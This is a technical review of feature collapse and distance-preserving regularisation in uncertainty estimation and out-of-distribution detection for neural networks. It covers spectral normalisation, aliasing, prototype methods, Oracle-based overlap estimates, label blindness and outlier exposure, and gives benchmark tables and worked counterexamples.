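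The proof covers all possible arrays of pixel values, most of which look like noise, so it doesn't show that any two photographs get the same features. For example, f(x) = x₁ maps (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to the same value, but it preserves distances on data where x₂ is always zero. If photographs occupy a thin enough part of pixel space, 512 features could in principle keep them all apart.

### Searching for collapsed pairs

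Smith and colleagues also describe how to find different inputs with nearly identical features. A small step t changes the features by about J(x)t, where the Jacobian J(x) holds the derivative of each feature with respect to each input value. With 3,072 input values and 512 features, J(x)t is zero in at least 2,560 independent directions. A step of length ε in one of these directions changes the features only by an amount proportional to ε². The search then recomputes the directions and takes another step.

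After k steps of length ε in roughly the same direction, the input has moved about kε but the features have moved only about kε². Halving the step length and doubling the number of steps covers the same distance with half the change in the features.

The function f(x) = x₁² + x₂² has two inputs and one feature. An input starts at (1, 0), where f is 1, and moves in steps of length ε, each at right angles to the line from the origin to its current position. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step adds exactly ε² to f. After 30 steps of length 0.1, the input is about 2.1 from its starting point and f is 1.3. After 3,000 steps of length 0.001, the input is 2.0 from its starting point and f is only 1.003.

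Finding these directions exactly takes too much computation in a large network. The practical version picks a random direction at each step, removes the part that would change the distance between the current features and the original ones, and moves the input along what remains. The researchers ran it on CIFAR-10 images until each image had moved by about 4.5, or roughly 0.08 per input value. The table shows how far the features moved.

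| Normalisation limit | Any change to the image | Only fine detail changed | Only coarse content changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| None | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The strictest limit made the search harder, since the features moved a third farther than they did without normalisation. These distances are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the features of two unrelated photographs usually are. The search also alters images deliberately, so its success is weak evidence of how often an unaltered photograph of a house number has features close to those of a truck.

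### What downsampling removes

Much of the loss occurs in the layers that shrink the image. A convolution with stride 2 gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by discarding every second row and column. Training can adjust the convolution's weights but not which rows and columns are discarded.

Consider two wave patterns in a row of eight pixels.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
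|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse wave | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fine wave | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

The rows are 2.8 apart. Keeping only the even positions turns both into (1, 0, −1, 0), so every later layer produces the same output for both. This is called aliasing. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, representing a wave faithfully takes at least two samples per cycle. When every other pixel is discarded, the wave must be at least four original pixels long, but the fine wave repeats every 2.7 pixels.

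Some networks blur the image before discarding pixels. The fine wave then fades to a uniform grey instead of turning into a coarse wave. This still merges inputs, because the fine wave now looks the same as a blank row, and the network loses as many independent directions as it would without the blur. But the loss is easier to predict, because coarse content passes through nearly unchanged.

A network could preserve fine detail by moving it into extra channels, for example one for the even positions and another for the odd ones. The wide ResNet commonly used for CIFAR-10 has room for this, since its last feature maps hold 40,960 numbers, far more than the image, before the final averaging reduces them to 640. But training for accuracy favors keeping the detail only if it helps to predict the label.

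### Preserving coarse content

Because coarse content survives downsampling, Smith and colleagues ask whether residual blocks preserve it. Let H be a filter that keeps only waves slow enough to survive. Take a block f(x) = x + g(x) in which g consists of convolutions and ReLUs and multiplies distances by at most a, with a below 1. Their theorem gives a bound of the form

‖Hf(x) − Hf(y)‖ ≥ (1 − a) ‖Hx − Hy‖.

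The distance guarantee requires the difference x − y to be "low-frequency dominant", which means that the coarse band contains at least as much of the difference as any other frequency band of the same width.

The argument depends on how the operations in g change the image. A convolution multiplies each wave in the image by a number, so it can't turn fine detail into coarse content. A ReLU can, because setting negative values to zero spreads each wave over other frequencies. But if the coarse band already has more content than any other band, this spreading should only reduce that content. In that case g cannot increase the coarse distance, and the usual triangle inequality for residual blocks gives the bound.

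However, the condition is too weak to support this conclusion. Consider rows of four pixels, where only the average counts as coarse content, and a residual block x + g(x) with g(x) = −(8/11) max(0, x), which multiplies distances by at most 8/11. The rows (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, −0.9) and (0, 0, 0, 0) have averages of 0.6 and 0. Their difference meets the condition, since its Fourier coefficient has size 2.4 for the average and 2 for each of the other three frequencies. The block turns the first row into (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.9), which averages zero, and leaves the second unchanged. The coarse distance falls to zero because the ReLU converts fine detail into a higher average, which makes g's output large enough to cancel the original average of 0.6.

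A stricter condition repairs the result. H never increases a distance, so

‖Hf(x) − Hf(y)‖ ≥ ‖Hx − Hy‖ − a‖x − y‖.

If a is 0.5 and the coarse distance is 95% of the full distance between the images, the coarse distance after the block is still at least 45% of that full distance.

For a whole network, the condition must hold again at every later block. Smith and colleagues have not proved this for their version, and they think it is impossible without further assumptions or changes to the architecture. The search results support their doubt. Coarse changes moved the features less than fine changes did, although the theory predicts the opposite. When they forced the condition to hold by filtering out fine detail after every block, the search could no longer find coarse changes that barely moved the features, but accuracy fell substantially.

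On ordinary images from CIFAR-10, the condition held for 66% of the inputs tested, but for only about a fifth at some inner layers of loosely normalised networks. Yet g shrank the coarse distances in every case tested, at every block, even without normalisation. On MNIST, g failed to shrink the coarse distance at the first block in 31% to 45% of cases when the limit was 3 or higher or there was no limit.

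### Where standard networks depart further

Smith and colleagues had to modify their networks for these tests because standard networks depart from the theory in other ways. SNGP, DDU and DUE all set their normalisation limits above 1. DUE's limit is 3, so g can stretch distances up to ninefold if it contains two convolutions.

Batch normalisation can stretch distances further. It divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale, so a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1.2 is stretched by a factor of 12. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found factors of up to about 12 in trained ResNets. Limiting only the convolutions therefore does not limit how much g can stretch distances. Forcing the batch normalisation factors below 1 made training difficult, so the modified networks have these layers between the residual blocks instead of inside g.

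Standard networks also change the path that carries x past g. In blocks that shrink the image, this path often contains a learned convolution, so the block no longer adds an unchanged copy of its input. The modified networks use a fixed blur instead, which leaves coarse content nearly intact.

### Whether pixel distance is worth preserving

Even a perfect guarantee would preserve the wrong distances if pixel distance did not reflect relevant novelty. Raising every value of a 32-by-32 colour image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the picture slightly brighter and moves it a Euclidean distance of about 5.5. Changing each value in a four-by-four patch by 0.8 moves the image the same distance, but could add a small unfamiliar object. The bi-Lipschitz condition sets the same bounds on how far the features move in both cases.

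Postels and colleagues consider such distances meaningless for images and suggest that this explains one of their results. They trained four methods on handwritten digits with different strengths of regularisation, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. Stronger regularisation clearly improved the uncertainty scores only for MIR, which preserves information by training its features to reconstruct the input (rank correlation 0.96). It made the scores worse for DUQ (−0.83), and the relationship was weaker for SNGP and DDU. However, the networks were small and fully connected, with three hidden layers and apparently no residual connections. Without residual connections, spectral normalisation sets no lower bound on the distances between features, so the weak results for SNGP and DDU may have nothing to do with the choice of distance.

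Preserving irrelevant differences can also make a classifier less accurate when the appearance of its inputs changes. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits and tested them on coloured ones. The bi-Lipschitz constraint lowered performance on the coloured digits. They suggest the constraint forces the features to encode colour, which the classifier then wrongly uses. The same sensitivity to colour could help a detector flag the coloured digits.

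Defenders of the constraint can accept much of this criticism and still argue that approximate distance preservation works. Smith and colleagues set out to explain why these methods perform well, not to show that they fail. Mukhoti and colleagues base their case on experiments in which a simple density over the features of a regularised residual network outperformed DUQ and SNGP. Pairs of inputs that collide somewhere in pixel space are a serious concern for anyone who expects deliberate attacks, but less so when the unfamiliar inputs are ordinary photographs, which only have to end up farther from the training features than familiar photographs do.

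### Independent evaluations

How well approximate preservation works depends on the task. Postels and colleagues tested whether models are more uncertain when they are wrong, as inputs gradually become harder. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at increasing severity to CIFAR images and street scenes. They also simulated driving scenes with fading daylight and increasing rain. In these tests, the AUROC is the probability that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one.

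| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

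SNGP was the best of the three single-pass methods. The paper says it consistently outperformed softmax entropy, but the two were practically tied on simulated driving. DDU did worst throughout. On simulated driving it was slightly worse than chance, so it tended to rate pixels the model labelled wrongly as more familiar than those the model labelled correctly.

This is partly because DDU's density does not use the predicted class probabilities. An unusual image can be easy to classify, and an ordinary one can be ambiguous. DDU uses softmax entropy to measure ambiguity, so the density was not designed to do well on this test by itself. But someone who uses the density to decide when to distrust a driving system would still be badly misled.

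DDU also does poorly in some tests of detection itself. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested how well 18 methods could distinguish clean images from mildly corrupted ones, using ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The corruption reduced accuracy by 27%. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis score came first, but it had been tuned on the same corruptions, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. DUQ was too unstable and needed too much memory to train on ImageNet.

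In 2026, Hofman and colleagues compared the methods on entire datasets of unfamiliar images. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not reported | not reported |
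| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU again matched an ensemble. On ImageNet, it beat the softmax network by two points on far images but lost by almost ten on near ones. SNGP was worse than the softmax network in all four comparisons, although it had done well in the earlier test of error detection.

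SNGP's result also depends on how uncertainty is measured. Its AUROC on SVHN was 88.4 with mutual information but 56.8 with a measure that is zero whenever all sampled predictions agree on the most likely class.

Active learning gave equally uneven results. On CIFAR-10, DUQ's accuracy averaged 0.824 over the rounds of labelling, compared with 0.815 for an ordinary network that chose images by the gap between its two highest probabilities and 0.843 for an ensemble. But on a table of handwritten-letter measurements, DUQ averaged 0.202 and SNGP 0.286, while an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples averaged 0.934. That difference is too large to be plausibly explained by a poor choice of examples, so DUQ and SNGP probably failed to train properly on this data.

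These evaluations compare complete methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the distance constraint. Charpentier and colleagues come closer by varying the parts of DUE and of NatPN, a method that estimates a density on the features. Changing the prior, including the kernel of DUE's Gaussian process, made little difference, but changing the training data made a large one. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, DUE's average detection score over five unfamiliar datasets was 80.0 without pretraining, 72.4 after pretraining on a tenth of CIFAR-100, 81.7 after pretraining on all of it, and 90.2 after pretraining on ImageNet.

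Training the feature extractor and the output layer together also worked better on most measures than freezing the extractor. Larger feature vectors tended to improve accuracy, but very large ones made training numerically unstable and could hurt detection. The bi-Lipschitz constraint improved detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or microscope images of tissue.

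### Prototypes instead of a constraint

Some researchers have dropped the constraint altogether. LDU (latent discriminant deterministic uncertainty), which Franchi and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares each feature vector with a set of learned reference vectors called prototypes. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) build on this idea in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*. Their method, DDAR, computes the cosine between the feature vector z and each of 64 or 256 prototypes, and passes the results to a centroid layer like DUQ's. Two extra loss terms are meant to keep the prototypes apart and to stop the network from relying on only one of them. (As printed, the first term has the wrong sign, and minimising it would pull the prototypes together.)

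The case against the constraint uses a theorem about Gaussian inputs. If a function with a single output stretches distances by a factor of at most τ, and the inputs have standard deviation σ, the output differs from its mean by more than s with probability at most 2 exp(−s²/2τ²σ²). Zhang and colleagues conclude that a smaller τ means more feature collapse. But the theorem bounds only the absolute spread of the output. The function f(x) = 0.001x has a very small τ but keeps all inputs distinct, and a score that divides the output by its spread on the training data would lose nothing.

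The paper's claim that DDAR preserves distances is also too strong. Its proof gives only an upper bound, which does not prevent collapse, and starts from z rather than the input. Any protection against collapse must therefore come from how the new loss terms shape f during training.

The reported AUROCs are close together, with SVHN as the unfamiliar dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
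| One softmax network | 0.928 | 0.763 |
| DUQ | 0.939 | 0.777 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.936 | 0.826 |
| LDU | 0.945 | 0.822 |
| DDAR, 256 prototypes | 0.949 | 0.829 |
| Ten softmax networks | 0.947 | 0.832 |

DDAR leads the single-pass methods by 0.004 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 on CIFAR-100, which is no more than the variation between runs. The comparison also may not be entirely fair, since some results come from other papers. The paper says every method used a fully connected residual network with 12 layers of 128 units, but such a network could hardly reach the reported 94% to 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

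Zhang and colleagues present DDAR as suitable for any architecture, including those without residual connections. But the network they describe has them, and so does BERT, which they use for a test on chatbot requests. DDAR equalled SNGP on that test; both had an AUROC of 0.969. The experiments therefore show that a method can do well without spectral normalisation, but not that it can do well without residual connections.

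### How much residual connections explain

Charpentier and colleagues compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections alone and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. They attribute most of the reduction in feature collapse to the residual connections. In theory, residual connections alone guarantee nothing, because each block outputs x + g(x) and g(x) could cancel x. But in the CIFAR-10 networks that Smith and colleagues trained without normalisation, g shrank the coarse differences between inputs at every block, so it could not have cancelled them.

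The same study measured detection at different normalisation limits, always with residual connections and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Normalisation limit | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 93.5 | 86.9 |
| 3 | 95.8% | 94.1 | 89.7 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| None | 95.5% | 95.6 | 90.2 |

The networks without normalisation had the highest average AUROC on both datasets. The differences on SVHN were small compared with the variation between runs, but on CIFAR-100 the limit of 0.9 clearly made detection worse. That limit is also the only one in the table that is below 1, which the theory requires.

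Mukhoti and colleagues, by contrast, found that normalisation helped DDU on SVHN but hardly at all on CIFAR-100. The results may differ because the two studies used different versions of the wide ResNet.

The best evidence that normalisation itself helps is still Liu and colleagues' test of SNGP with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. In that test, adding normalisation improved wide ResNets that already had residual connections and a Gaussian process output.

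## How much overlap remains in large pretrained models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from at most 50,000 small images. A network trained on millions of photographs has to represent many more differences, so unfamiliar images may overlap less with familiar ones in its features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the remaining overlap in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that no increase in scale will fix detectors built on ordinary classifiers, because these detectors flag unusual features or uncertain labels, and neither is the same as coming from a different distribution.

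In one small example, a ResNet-18 trained only on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified test images with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of just 0.537. Features that separate cats from vehicles probably fit dogs as well, and training did not require the network to distinguish the two animals.

A plot of the features along their two main directions shows the dogs almost entirely overlapping the cats. But a ResNet-18 has 512 features, and the other 510 directions could still separate them. The score of 0.537 doesn't establish collapse either, because a badly chosen score can fail on features that differ. To establish it, we need to estimate how well the best possible detector would do.

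### Splitting the error

Li and colleagues estimate this overlap in larger networks by training a linear classifier to tell the last-layer features of ImageNet photographs from those of an unfamiliar dataset, then testing it on held-out images. They call the classifier the Oracle because it trains on examples of the unfamiliar data, which a real detector would not have. One minus its AUROC is their estimate of the error due to indistinguishable features. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) had used a similar probe to judge whether benchmarks were too easy.

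A second estimate covers the error due to irrelevant features, which differ between images but not between the two datasets. The researchers apply principal component analysis to the familiar and unfamiliar features together and keep the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gives the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. The estimate is the improvement over the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

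Suppose one feature has mean 0 for familiar images and mean 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and another 100 features follow a standard Gaussian for all images.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier trained on both sets | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis distance, relevant feature only | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all 101 features | 0.58 |

The full Mahalanobis distance has an error of 0.42. Overlap in the relevant feature accounts for 0.08 of this, and the 100 irrelevant features account for 0.28. The remaining 0.06 arises because a distance gives −2 and 2 the same score, although unfamiliar images tend to have positive values.

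Li and colleagues measured these parts for two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from Textures, iNaturalist's nature photographs, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Selecting components raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the Oracle. Much of the error therefore came from the score, which did not use differences that were still present in the features.

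This doesn't give practitioners a better detector, because the best components depend on the unfamiliar data. On the smaller vision transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but clearly worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

The best weighting of directions varies in the same way. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the directions with the least variance held most of the signal separating SVHN from CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues found the reverse for a ResNet-50 and ImageNet-OOD. Detection steadily improved as they moved the covariance matrix towards the identity, which reduces the weight on low-variance directions, even though the fitted density described familiar images less and less well.

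### What the Oracle can miss

Li and colleagues call the Oracle's error irreducible, but the Oracle is linear, so a more flexible classifier might separate more of the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. Suppose one feature is close to 0 for all familiar images and is −3 or 3 equally often for unfamiliar ones. A linear classifier can only rank the images by the feature's value, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, while the distance from 0 separates them perfectly.

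Some indirect evidence suggests that this matters in real networks. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compared linear classifiers with small nonlinear ones on features of corrupted CIFAR images and found that the nonlinear ones were more accurate, particularly on the third-to-last layer. The classifiers predicted the images' classes, though, not whether the images were unfamiliar.

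Errors in the datasets can also inflate the estimated overlap. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) cites work by Bitterwolf and colleagues, which found that more than half the images in some widely used OOD test sets show objects from familiar classes. No features could correctly separate these images from the familiar ones.

But the Oracle can also make collapse look much smaller than it is. For example, collapse would be complete if every unfamiliar image had exactly the features of a typical image from one of 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with the images spread evenly over those 100. Someone with only familiar images for comparison would see nothing unusual. The Oracle, however, could learn to flag every image that looks like one of those 100 classes. It would wrongly flag only a tenth of familiar images, so its AUROC could reach 0.95. Li and colleagues' method would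 then attribute an error of only 0.05 to indistinguishable features.

For the same reason, an Oracle trained to separate dogs from a balanced mix of airplanes, cats and trucks could reach 0.83 just by separating animals from vehicles, even if dogs and cats had identical features. Training it on dogs and cats alone would test for collapse more directly.

In one case from Balachandran's work, a detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far below chance. The memos were supposed to be unfamiliar, but they were in both the network's training data and the detector's examples of familiar documents. A linear classifier trained on memos and familiar documents still separated the two perfectly. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911.

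Similar results can occur without any such mistake. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, a linear classifier trained on features from both datasets reached 0.953, while the better of two ordinary distance scores reached only 0.635. Balachandran explains that CIFAR-10's broad categories fall within the range covered by CIFAR-100's finer ones. This is compatible with many individual CIFAR-10 images having familiar features, even though the two datasets differ overall.

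Balachandran presents these findings as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. Both studies found that a detector can do better with unfamiliar examples than without them, and Balachandran explains the gap similarly. A detector given only familiar data can measure how far an input lies from those data but can't determine which direction matters. In the clean tests, the gap ranged from almost nothing for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 0.29 for a newsgroup about Mac hardware.

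### Evidence in earlier layers

Even a perfect classifier on the last layer's features would limit only detectors that use those features. Let E be the features of the last layer and R those of all earlier layers. If P is their joint distribution for familiar images and Q the one for unfamiliar images, the Kullback–Leibler divergence splits as

KL(P(R,E) ‖ Q(R,E)) = KL(P(E) ‖ Q(E)) + E_P[KL(P(R|E) ‖ Q(R|E))].

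The first term on the right is the difference visible in the last layer. The second is any additional difference in the paths that images with the same final features took through the network. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to motivate a detector that follows each image through the network.

At each layer, the method subtracts the average features of the image's predicted class, then uses a small network to predict what remains in the next layer. The score adds up the prediction errors, measured relative to those on familiar images. The method combines this score with an ordinary last-layer score, using only familiar data.

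The combination lowered FPR95 in 131 of 152 comparisons with a last-layer Mahalanobis score, by 4.3 percentage points on average. It also helped with strongly pretrained models. Adding it to a nearest-neighbour score lowered FPR95 in all 12 pairings of four benchmarks with DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, by an average of 13 points. The gains were smallest on the hardest ImageNet tests, where the unfamiliar classes closely resemble familiar ones.

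These gains show that the whole network can achieve a lower error than the one measured on its last layer. They don't prove that the last layer had lost the information, because the earlier layers may have compensated for a last-layer score that used it badly.

Earlier layers seem to help most when the training data are narrow. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) joins the features of several layers into one vector and fits a single model to it. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this gave an AUROC of 89.96, almost the same as the 89.88 from a length-normalised Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. The AUROC rose from 80.7 to 92.0 for a network trained on tissue images and from 71.7 to 92.6 for one trained on endoscopic video. This fits the argument in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a classifier trained on one domain can lose the features that identify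 the domain.

Choosing a few layers by hand is less reliable because, as *Mysteries of the Deep* reports, the best combinations differ greatly between datasets. It also reports that CLIP's layers differ more from one another than those of supervised networks, so combining them adds more variety.

### Larger models and broader data

Li and colleagues repeated their analysis on twelve models, from a ResNet-18 to the internet-pretrained DINOv2 ViT-G/14. With ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar data, the error from indistinguishable features fell only slowly as models grew, and it was still over 5% for the DINOv2 model. The best of six standard detection scores was consistently worse than the Oracle.

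If that error is 5%, the Oracle's AUROC is 0.95, and the total variation distance between the two sets of features must be at least 0.68. The DINOv2 features therefore differ substantially between the datasets. But we can't infer from this how many individual images look familiar, as the example with 100 classes shows.

Softmax confidence also improves with scale but remains far from reliable. The table gives its FPR95, with ImageNet as the familiar data.

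| Model | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 71% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 55% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 69% | 54% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56% | 48% |

The choice of score causes part of the problem. When the largest class output before the softmax was used instead, the DINOv2 model accepted 45% of ImageNet-OOD images and 34% of texture images.

A larger comparison of 54 models, with nine kinds of architecture and six kinds of pretraining, plotted the AUROC of softmax confidence against ImageNet accuracy. It therefore doesn't measure overlap between features. Up to about 75% accuracy, detection of unfamiliar images improved almost linearly with accuracy. Above that, results on ImageNet-OOD depended more on the pretraining data.

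Some of the best models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Their AUROC rose sharply, although their accuracy barely changed. This is good evidence that seeing similar examples in pretraining helps, but weaker evidence about objects nobody anticipated, because these models had already seen the kinds of objects that the test treats as new.

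Li and colleagues also looked for groups of images on which detection fails badly. On images from the "striped" class of Textures, detection based on the class outputs was close to chance for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. This result is only weak evidence about the features, which might still separate striped images from ImageNet photographs.

It's also debatable whether a striped image is a fair example of an unfamiliar input, because ImageNet has a zebra class and a close-up of stripes could show part of a zebra. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling* found that many of its detector's mistakes on photographs came from genuine overlap between familiar and unfamiliar categories, or from images that resembled an ImageNet scene.

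Detection can also fail because the classifier is uncertain about familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label could be right. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to around 0.6. Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated the same confusion between ambiguity and unfamiliarity with ambiguous digits, and it can occur without any feature collapse.

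### Learning without class labels

Training with class labels may lead a network to discard information that doesn't help separate the classes, so training without labels might preserve more. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, trains a network to match altered copies of the same image and to tell different images apart.

But this task also determines what the network can discard. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* proves a label blindness theorem for the case where the discarded information is exactly what defines the classes. Its argument has four steps:

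1. An input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task depends only on x₁, while the class labels depend only on x₂.
2. The features z contain everything needed for the task and otherwise as little as possible, because training minimises I(x; z) − β I(z; task).
3. Any information about x₂ would increase the first term without helping with the task, so the best features contain none.
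4. Restricting the training set to certain classes changes the distribution of x₂ but not that of x₁. Choosing different familiar classes therefore doesn't help.

Suppose a network is trained on happy and sad faces, and the task only requires telling people apart. The network then gives angry faces the same distribution of features as the training faces, so no score computed from those features can distinguish the two better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

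*Domain Feature Collapse* assumes the second step for supervised training, and the same objection applies because real training doesn't explicitly minimise I(x; z). Exact independence is also rare in photographs. For partial dependence, the paper uses Fano's inequality, which implies that when the features contain little information about the label, predictions of it must often be wrong.

Training with and without labels can discard different information, so which one detects better depends on how the unfamiliar images differ.

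To test for label blindness, the researchers removed a random quarter of the classes from each of three datasets and treated those classes as unfamiliar. Familiar and unfamiliar images then come from the same source and can look very similar. They call this adjacent OOD detection. The table shows the average AUROC over three random splits.

| Method | Training signal | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
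|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Class labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | Altered copies | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | Altered copies | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | Images with text | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

SimCLR was close to chance on faces and cars, as label blindness would predict. But the experiment used only distance scores, which can miss information in the features. A linear classifier trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar expressions would have tested the explanation more directly. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) uses the error of such a classifier as its theoretical measure of when labels help.

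SimCLR did much better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes look less alike, and also did well when the unfamiliar images came from very different datasets. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore fail to reveal label blindness, because a method can pass them by detecting differences in background or style.

CLIPN builds on CLIP, so it learns from the text that accompanies images. The paper attributes CLIPN's success with cars to pretraining captions, which often name the make and model. Words such as "angry" are less specific to facial expressions, since they also accompany other pictures, such as one of a fist. On faces, even the best of CLIPN's three scores reached only 58.7. Image–text training preserves the features people tend to write about, which may not be the ones that distinguish an unfamiliar class.

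*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a severe loss of rank in single-domain networks trained on labels alone, meaning that their features vary in only a few independent directions. Its method keeps the labels but adds guidance from a teacher network.

### Training on examples of unfamiliar data

Outlier exposure gives the loss a direct interest in unfamiliar inputs. It adds a set of outlier images to the training data and teaches the network to give them equal probabilities for all K classes. The loss is

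E_in[−log p(y|x)] + α E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x)],

where the first average is over familiar images, the second is over outliers, and α sets the weight of the outliers.

We can work out the ideal prediction at any point x. If d_in(x) and d_out(x) are the densities of familiar images and outliers there, it is

π p_in(y|x) + (1 − π)/K, with π = d_in(x) / (d_in(x) + α d_out(x)).

This has the same form as the cautious prediction that Liu and colleagues derived from their worst-case argument, with π now estimated from the outliers. For example, π is 2/3 when α = 0.5 and the densities are equal. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that many methods trained on outliers estimate combinations of the same few quantities.

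Outlier exposure can also prevent collapse between familiar images and the training outliers. If the two had the same features, the network could not be confident on one and uncertain on the other. The loss does not guarantee that other kinds of unfamiliar images will have different features from familiar ones.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six unfamiliar datasets but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like the outliers. It also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of the same classes with a changed appearance, which included corrupted CIFAR-10 images and images from STL-10 and CINIC-10.

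The training loss doesn't require this drop in accuracy, because the ideal prediction adds the same amount to every class and so leaves the most probable class unchanged. The drop must come from how a real network generalises between the training points. The choice of outliers may also have made it worse, because STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 consist of ImageNet photographs, as does Tiny ImageNet. The network may have learned to treat some qualities of those photographs as signs of an outlier, but that can't explain a drop in accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

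Adding a separate class for "anything else" has similar limits. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

One can instead model the density of the images directly, without a classifier that could discard information. But even an exact density may not be the best detector. In the invented example above, ranking images by the exact density of the relevant feature gives an AUROC of 0.86, the same as the Mahalanobis distance, whereas ranking them by the feature's value, from low to high, gives 0.92. Li and colleagues found that the loss of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures, because the model could often reconstruct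 them accurately despite never having trained on them.

### Hidden states in language models

Li and colleagues report a similar failure in language. They used BART, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the multi-genre Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but four scores based on its class outputs accepted as familiar between 95.0% and 95.7% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. Random scoring would accept 95%.

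For QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, the paper's text gives a rate above 92%, but its detailed results range from 83% to 88%. All of these figures come from the outputs, so they show poor detection but not whether the hidden states overlapped.

It is also unclear whether a detector should flag SNLI. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the change between them is a covariate shift, and a model that has learned the task well should be able to handle SNLI's captions.

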